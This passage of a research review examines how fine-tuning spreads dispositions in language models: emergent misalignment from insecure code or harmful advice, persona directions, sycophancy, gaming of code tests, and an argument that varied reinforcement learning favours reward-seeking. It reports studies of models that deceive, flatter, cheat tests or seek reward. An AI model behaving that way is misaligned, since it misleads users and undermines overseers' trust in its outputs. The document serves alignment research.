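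### Similar topics and similar tasks

The researchers did not measure how similar their domains were, so nobody yet knows whether the slopes vary with similarity. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested the effect of similarity more directly. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing), trained a model on harmful responses for one of the twelve combinations, and tested it on all of them.

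Harmful behavior spread more readily to other topics than to other tasks. For example, models trained on harmful tutoring were more often harmful when tutoring, whatever the subject, than models trained on harmful critiques were. Harmful behavior also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both can involve telling the user what to do.

To control similarity precisely, Askin and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two acceptable answers, such as the first or last item in a sequence. They first taught the model to prefer one kind of answer everywhere, then trained it to give the other kind for one combination of topic and task. The new preference spread more to combinations whose topic or task was more similar to the trained one, and similarity of task mattered more. This is the clearest evidence that similarity affects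 spread, and it suggests that researchers should judge how similar described behaviors are more by what a response does than by its subject.

Another experiment shows why a difference between two directions can be hard to interpret. Askin and colleagues made one copy of Qwen3-14B harmful in a single combination of topic and task, then trained a fresh copy to imitate its word probabilities. The table shows how often the fresh copy gave harmful responses.

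| Harmful copy trained on | Medical tutoring | Medical advice | Financial tutoring | Sports summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 74.8% | 45.2% | 25.8% |
| Sports summaries | 8.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% | 24.5% |

Harmfulness spread from medical tutoring to sports summaries three times as much as in the other direction. But the model trained on sports summaries was seldom harmful even in sports summaries, so it had less harmfulness to spread. Summaries also leave little room for harm, because a summary that departs far from the text is a bad summary. Askin and colleagues had a judge model rate how much room each prompt leaves for a harmful but coherent answer, and prompts with more room produced more harmful answers after training. This may be why training on medical tutoring led to even more harm in medical advice than in medical tutoring itself.

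The topic may matter less because different kinds of harmful training use the same parts of a model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that four unrelated domains share a small set of directions in the original model's internal activity. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. This fits the idea that the training selects a character the model had already learned.

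Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, proposed measuring similarity from a model's internal activity rather than people's opinions. Before fine-tuning, they measured how much of the model's activity on a test question lay along the main directions of its activity on the training questions. When this overlap was greater, fine-tuning changed the model's activity on the test and training questions in more similar ways. Similar changes in activity can still produce different answers, so this does not yet explain the slopes. But the overlap from medicine to sports can differ from the overlap from sports to medicine, which might help explain an asymmetry like OLMo's.

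Such a measure would be useful because people are poor at guessing what training will do. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched for ordinary-looking training data that changes a model's behavior in an unrelated way. When they showed machine learning researchers examples from 64 datasets, the researchers predicted a side effect correctly 63% of the time, where random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. A frontier language model was correct 86% of the time. The search favored surprising datasets, so people would probably do better with typical training data. However, Ye and colleagues cite a real case in which data meant to teach business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

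### Which bad behaviors increase

Emergent misalignment consists of several behaviors, and their similarity to the trained behavior might determine which ones increase. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), training GPT-4o on insecure code increased deception by 23.1 percentage points, more than it increased misbehavior on any of the other five tests. The paper suggests that the model may treat handing over insecure code without disclosing that it is insecure as a kind of deception.

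In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on thirteen harmful datasets and tested eight behaviors, including deception, flattery and discrimination. Deception increased more than any other behavior for nine of the datasets, so its increase after training on insecure code may have little to do with the code.

Their result depends partly on how they measured increases. For each behavior, they calculated

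shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

An increase from 60% to 80% gives a shift of 0.5, while an increase from 5% to 25% gives 0.21. Deception was already common before training, at 46% to 70%, so this measure makes increases in deception look larger than percentage points would.

Domingues and colleagues also found that models with similar rates of misaligned answers to the usual general questions could differ greatly in which behaviors had increased. An average adoption rate across a described category could hide the same kind of difference. For example, two models might both adopt 40% of the described habits on average, one through the coding habits and the other through the habits in foreign languages.

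### Training only some of the layers

How far a disposition spreads also depends on which parts of the model are trained. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* the researchers sometimes trained only three of them. The slope for unsafe advice from medicine to home repairs was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Training the last three gave the lower slope in 48 of 50 combinations of model and domain pair.

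Other comparisons matched runs that had almost the same rate of unsafe answers in the trained domain. When this rate was at least 50%, training the last layers led to fewer unsafe answers in the other domain in 94% of comparisons, with a median difference of 28 percentage points. Across all matched runs, including those where the model had learned little, the median difference was only 2 points. For sycophancy, the choice of layers generally made no difference to the slope.

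The psychological accounts can't explain this effect, because the premise, conclusion and property all stay the same. Gradient descent may explain it, because only the parameters that training can change contribute to the spread. Medicine and home repairs may have more in common in the early layers than in the late ones. A study comparing typical and odd training behaviors would therefore need to train the same layers in both cases.

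### Distance from the default persona

Zhao and colleagues' work on the Persona Hierarchy Model comes close to testing typicality. They found that behaviors spread further when training took place near the default persona, and distance from that persona resembles the distance Rips used to measure how typical an animal was. But they varied the instructions, so their result does not show whether a typical behavior spreads further than an odd one.

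They also found that earlier training can change how far a later behavior spreads. In one experiment, they trained a model to mention goblins without giving it special instructions, then trained it to be sycophantic under particular instructions. The model was sycophantic 7.4 percentage points more often under those instructions than under others, compared with 20.7 points without the goblin training. Mentioning goblins is unrelated to sycophancy, but learning to do it seems to have brought the special instructions closer to the model's default persona.

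Zhao and colleagues also largely kept a behavior from spreading to other instructions. They trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins when its instructions said "You are a helpful assistant". The trained model mentioned goblins in 56% of its responses under that instruction and 39% under others. When they added responses that the original model had written without special instructions to the training data, the rates were 63% and 4%.

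This supports the prediction that ordinary poems would keep a model trained on chocolate recipes from adding rhymed comments. Ordinary responses are evidence against a character who mentions goblins everywhere, but not against one who does so only when told to be a helpful assistant. Similarly, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on poisonous recipes for fish and safe recipes for other dishes, and these models misbehaved only when questions related to fish or the sea.

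### Bird names and sports teams

Some training data seems to imply a character without showing any obviously good or bad behavior. For example, Betley and colleagues reported in December 2025 that GPT-4.1, after training on archaic bird names, described the United States as having 38 states and behaved in many other ways as if it lived in the 19th century.

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, looked for a similar effect of geography. He trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name favorite sports teams from coastal American states and another to name teams from the South, with about a hundred short answers each. He expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the Southern copy more conservative. He tested this with nine questions chosen in advance, such as how much the model supported gay marriage on a scale from 0 to 9.

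Both copies changed in much the same way. For instance, both became more supportive of the right to bear arms, and both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, although the original model almost always answered 9. If Terry had trained only the Southern copy, these changes might have looked like evidence for his hypothesis.

Terry suggests that the training may have taught the models to express opinions, which the original model usually declines to do, or may have made them less coherent. When asked to explain its rating for abortion, the coastal copy once replied, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

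The outcomes may differ partly because a long list of outdated bird names is hard to explain unless the speaker lives in the past, while people of any political view may like a Southern team. The model may matter too. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Betley and colleagues found a much weaker effect of bird names in an open model and no significant effect in Qwen3-8B. Terry also used a Qwen model, so a larger or different model might have made the connection he expected.

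Documents could also supply the connection, as they did between cheese and pro-American politics in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Terry's models were not trained on documents connecting sports teams with politics. Adding such documents would show whether a described connection can give a clear direction to a change that otherwise lacks one.

### The same training at different points in pretraining

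Even the same training data can have opposite effects on versions of one model. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) took versions of OLMo 3 saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on insecure code. Some became more likely to choose misaligned answers, while others became slightly less likely to do so. The effect changed direction repeatedly over the course of pretraining, although performance on standard tests stayed stable. Each result was an average over four random seeds, so chance in a single fine-tuning run is unlikely to explain the changes.

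In a related test, Wen and colleagues gave the models a prompt with about a hundred facts about a historical figure, each of which could apply to many people. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 identified Hitler about 90% of the time late in pretraining. But its accuracy on further questions, such as who his doctor was, varied between 20% and 95% from one saved version to the next. A model can therefore recognize a character without reliably supplying the character's other traits, and adopting behaviors that were only described may require supplying them.

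Wen and colleagues think that general and superficial ways of solving a task compete for space in the model, and that the most recent pretraining data may determine which ones the model uses. Whatever the reason, one saved version may be a poor guide to how a model generalizes. OLMo's low slope from sports to medicine might also depend on when its pretraining ended. Repeating the experiment on neighboring versions would show whether the asymmetry comes from the two domains or from that particular version.

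## Whether more varied training spreads a disposition further

Most of these experiments trained a model in one domain at a time, so they can't show whether a disposition spreads further when the training covers several. Training can also be made more varied in different ways. A developer who has trained a model to write Python variable names in camelCase could add more Python programs, which are further examples of the same behavior, or habits for Kotlin and Perl, which are more behaviors of the same kind. Only adding a behavior of a different kind, such as writing rhymed comments after poems, would increase what psychologists call premise diversity.

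No study seems to have trained models on different behaviors from a described category while keeping the documents the same. Anthropic used three sets of 47 trained behaviors, but any two sets share at least 42. The evidence therefore comes from experiments that didn't use documents, and most of those experiments had another purpose.

Many of these experiments could not distinguish the similarity-coverage model from the Bayesian account, because both predict more spread from adding a behavior of a different kind. Their predictions differ only when the added behavior is of the same kind.

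### What counts as a different kind

Two training sets can differ in subject and still have nearly the same effect on a model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) trained models on different harmful datasets and compared the resulting directions in their internal activity that correspond to misalignment, using cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones). In an OLMo model, the similarity averaged 0.77 between bad medical advice and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between bad medical advice and insecure code. For this model, adding insecure code to bad medical advice would therefore make the training more varied in its effect than adding bad financial advice would.

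The format of the training data may matter as much as its subject. In the medical and financial datasets, people ask for advice, while the other dataset consists of code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* argues that format affects how well a dataset produces broad misalignment, even when the content is the same. Askin and colleagues similarly found that harmful behavior spreads more readily to new topics than to new tasks. A training set that covers medicine, finance and sports may therefore contain only one kind of behavior, even if it looks varied to a person.

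Different kinds of training data also tend to differ in unintended ways. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly made models misaligned and then realigned them. Alignment seemed to return quickly, but most of this effect disappeared when they controlled for response length. A comparison between five coding habits and five unrelated habits could easily have the same problem, because programs and poems differ in length.

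### More examples of one behavior

Training longer on a single behavior can spread a disposition without added variety. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* examined models at several points during fine-tuning and found that broad misalignment appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Only 2 of the 12 open models became broadly misaligned consistently across repeated runs. In a second experiment, with medical training, stopping early prevented the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

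This is more evidence that a model doesn't count every training response as a separate example under the size principle. If it did, it would generalize less as training continued, but the models that became misaligned generalized more. The result doesn't support the similarity-coverage model either, because repeating a premise doesn't change coverage. A simpler explanation is that more training by gradient descent changes the parameters more.

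An experiment on variety therefore has to control the amount of training, which is hard to do. If researchers keep the total at 6,000 examples and divide it among five behaviors, each behavior gets only 1,200. Domingues and colleagues required at least 4,000 examples in each dataset they used, to make it less likely that a weak result came from too little data. If a disposition spreads only after a model has thoroughly learned the trained behavior, the varied set could do worse just because the model learned none of the five well. If each behavior instead gets 6,000 examples, the varied set has five times as many examples as a set with one behavior. Researchers could report both comparisons, or compare models at the point where they show their trained behaviors equally often.

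Filling the remaining space with good examples creates another problem, because runs with fewer bad examples then have more good ones. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) describes 35 fine-tuning runs on GPT-4o, each with 6,000 examples about finance, health, law or coding. The share of correct examples ranged from 10% to 90%. On the persona account, correct answers are evidence against a harmful character, so this design changes the evidence for and against that character at the same time. Unrelated text would be a more neutral filler.

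### More kinds of task

The best-known evidence that more varied training helps is about abilities rather than dispositions. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) studied instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions. The researchers grouped the tasks into clusters and held out three: judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering factual questions from memory, and using common sense. They then trained on one to seven of the other clusters.

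Average performance on the held-out clusters rose as the researchers added training clusters, except when they added sentiment analysis, and it did not appear to level off at seven. They also excluded two clusters from training because they were too similar to the held-out tasks. Anthropic did not exclude similar habits when it held back one coding habit and trained the model on 14 others.

Each cluster is a different kind of task, so adding clusters comes close to increasing premise diversity. But each new cluster also added more tasks, and the researchers always added the clusters with the most tasks first. They therefore could not separate the effect of more tasks from the effect of more kinds of task, or tell whether sentiment analysis would have helped if added earlier. Sloman's model would predict sentiment analysis's failure to help if it shared no new features with the conclusion,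 but a single exception is weak evidence.

Performing a task well is also different from having a disposition. A model that has practiced translation and summarizing may only have become better at understanding instructions. It might be able to write a rhymed comment when asked but be no more inclined to add one unasked. The experiment doesn't separate the coverage and Bayesian predictions either, since additional kinds should help under both.

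### Cheating in one domain or three

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) measured a disposition more directly, by training a model to exploit its reward by flattering users (sycophancy), writing needlessly long answers, or gaming code tests, and measuring all three behaviors each time. Training only on code gaming raised the rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded sycophancy. Training only on sycophancy raised the rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

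They also trained a detector on one kind of cheating and tested whether it recognized the others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, detectors trained on sycophancy and tested on long answers, or the reverse, scored 0.75 to 0.77. Pairs that included code gaming scored only 0.55 to 0.62, which makes it the least typical of the three by this measure. Yet the researchers report that code gaming spread most strongly to the other domains, the opposite of what the typicality effect predicts. Sycophancy did slightly better on the two figures above, so code gaming's advantage must come from its effect on answer length. A detector may also rely on different features from those that make a behavior spread.

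Training on all three domains led to more cheating than training on any one of them, which the researchers take as a sign that the experiences build on each other. But this doesn't show that variety increases spread, because the model had been trained on every behavior they measured. They could have tested that by measuring a fourth kind of cheating, left out of training, and comparing a model trained on sycophancy and long answers with one trained on sycophancy and code gaming. The two models would differ in the diversity of their trained behaviors but not the number. To separate coverage from the size principle, the researchers would also have needed a model trained on sycophancy alone, to see whether adding long answers made the fourth behavior more or less common.

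Training data for such comparisons already exists. Domingues and colleagues collected 49 datasets from 19 domains, including insecure code, legal advice, mathematics and aesthetic preferences. Earlier work had reported that training on 41 of these datasets causes broad misalignment.

### Good behavior in one domain or twelve

The largest experiment of this kind comes from OpenAI and concerns good behavior. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote realistic conversations that test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, across twelve domains. In one conversation, someone wants to update the software of 620 warehouse robots to make their lights look brighter during a visit by important guests. A good answer avoids risking the whole fleet for the sake of appearance.

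The researchers replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared it with a model that received the same amount of ordinary training. They then repeated the experiment with a narrower selection of domains.

- With all twelve domains, the model did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 other evaluations, by an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53.
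- With health alone, it did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 points across all 19.
- With every domain except health and science, it still improved on health and mental health evaluations.

The averages for the narrow and broad training come from different evaluations, so the narrow training's apparent advantage is uncertain. Some of these evaluations also left little room for broader training to help. For example, the model trained only on health scored 0.983 out of 1 on one set of questions about alignment. Its score on a test of cheating in impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, so that test would be more useful for comparing narrow and broad training.

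Health conversations alone may also be quite varied. They can call for admitting ignorance, correcting an earlier mistake, or warning someone not to stop a medication suddenly. If the task matters more than the topic, adding eleven more domains changes the less important factor. A narrower training set would reward a single trait in a single domain.

Still, varied conversations did little unless the training also rewarded good behavior. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the full set of conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness and following instructions, they found no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations. Rewarding good behavior in the same conversations significantly improved results on seven of them.

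The spread from health to coding is also surprising because scores on different alignment evaluations were only weakly correlated across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, at about 0.11 on average. Judging by these scores, good behavior is a rather mixed category, and people usually hesitate to generalize from one part of a mixed category to the rest. The size principle would also favor the hypothesis that the model behaves well only when discussing health. But the persona account can explain the result more easily, because a person who is scrupulously honest about medicine and cheats at everything else is unlikely.

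Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the main experiment on gpt-oss-20B with openly available training data. The model improved in domains left out of training and on alignment tests. Results on other models were much weaker, perhaps because the training data was not good enough for them or because newer models had less room to improve.

Askin and colleagues also took models they had made harmful and trained them on good responses for a single combination of topic and task. For most combinations, this reduced harmful answers to almost zero, whatever task had made the model harmful. These models had behaved well before the harmful training, so the good responses may only have restored an old disposition. Variety may matter more for dispositions the model never had, such as satisfying the invented preferences of reward models.

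### Why varied rewards might favor seeking reward

For reinforcement learning, the online post *Physics of RL* proposes that training in more varied environments makes a model more likely to seek reward. An environment here is a type of task together with the way it is graded. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. These measurements could help test such proposals.

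A trait can spread without being rewarded itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulated a simple learner whose reward depended on the quality of its actions, and varied the correlation between quality and a second trait that had no effect on the reward. The second trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. In a single environment, many useless habits might be correlated with reward by chance. Across many environments, these chance correlations should partly cancel out, while a tendency to work out what the grader rewards could help in all of them.

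*Physics of RL* develops this argument in a toy model. Each of the learner's attempts either involves reasoning about reward or relies on a habit specific to the environment. The share of attempts that involve such reasoning, p, changes roughly as in the equation that biologists use for competing types in a population:

change in p ≈ speed × p × (1 − p) × (average reward with such reasoning − average reward without it)

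The learner can also improve at both approaches, and what it learns in one environment can carry over to others.

An example with invented numbers shows why variety might matter when the amount of training is fixed. Suppose that practice at reasoning about reward in one environment helps a tenth as much in every other environment, while practice at a local habit helps only in its own. With one environment, both get all the practice. With eleven, each local habit gets 1/11 of it, or 9%. Reasoning about reward gets the same 9% in each environment, plus a tenth of 9% from each of the other ten, for a total of 18%, so it improves twice as fast as the local habits.

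In the toy model, training on enough environments can make reward-seeking become dominant even if it was very rare at first. The number of environments needed rises as the starting rate falls, and the relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. This result assumes that reasoning about reward gives better results on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as local habits do. One commenter objected that the model leaves out how much training it takes to learn a skill. If reasoning about reward also requires local skill, improving that skill directly might work better.

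The argument is also more about the number of environments than the differences between them. *Physics of RL* assumes that less carries over between environments that are less alike. If the tenth in the example fell to a hundredth, reasoning about reward would get 10% of the practice and each local habit 9%, which would remove most of the advantage. Very similar environments are also a problem, because local habits would carry over between them too. The best set would have environments that require different habits but whose graders can be satisfied by the same kind of reasoning. The post proposes testing the argument by giving a language model a head start in reasoning about reward, then training it on larger and smaller subsets of the same environments to see whether it needs less of a head start with a larger subset.
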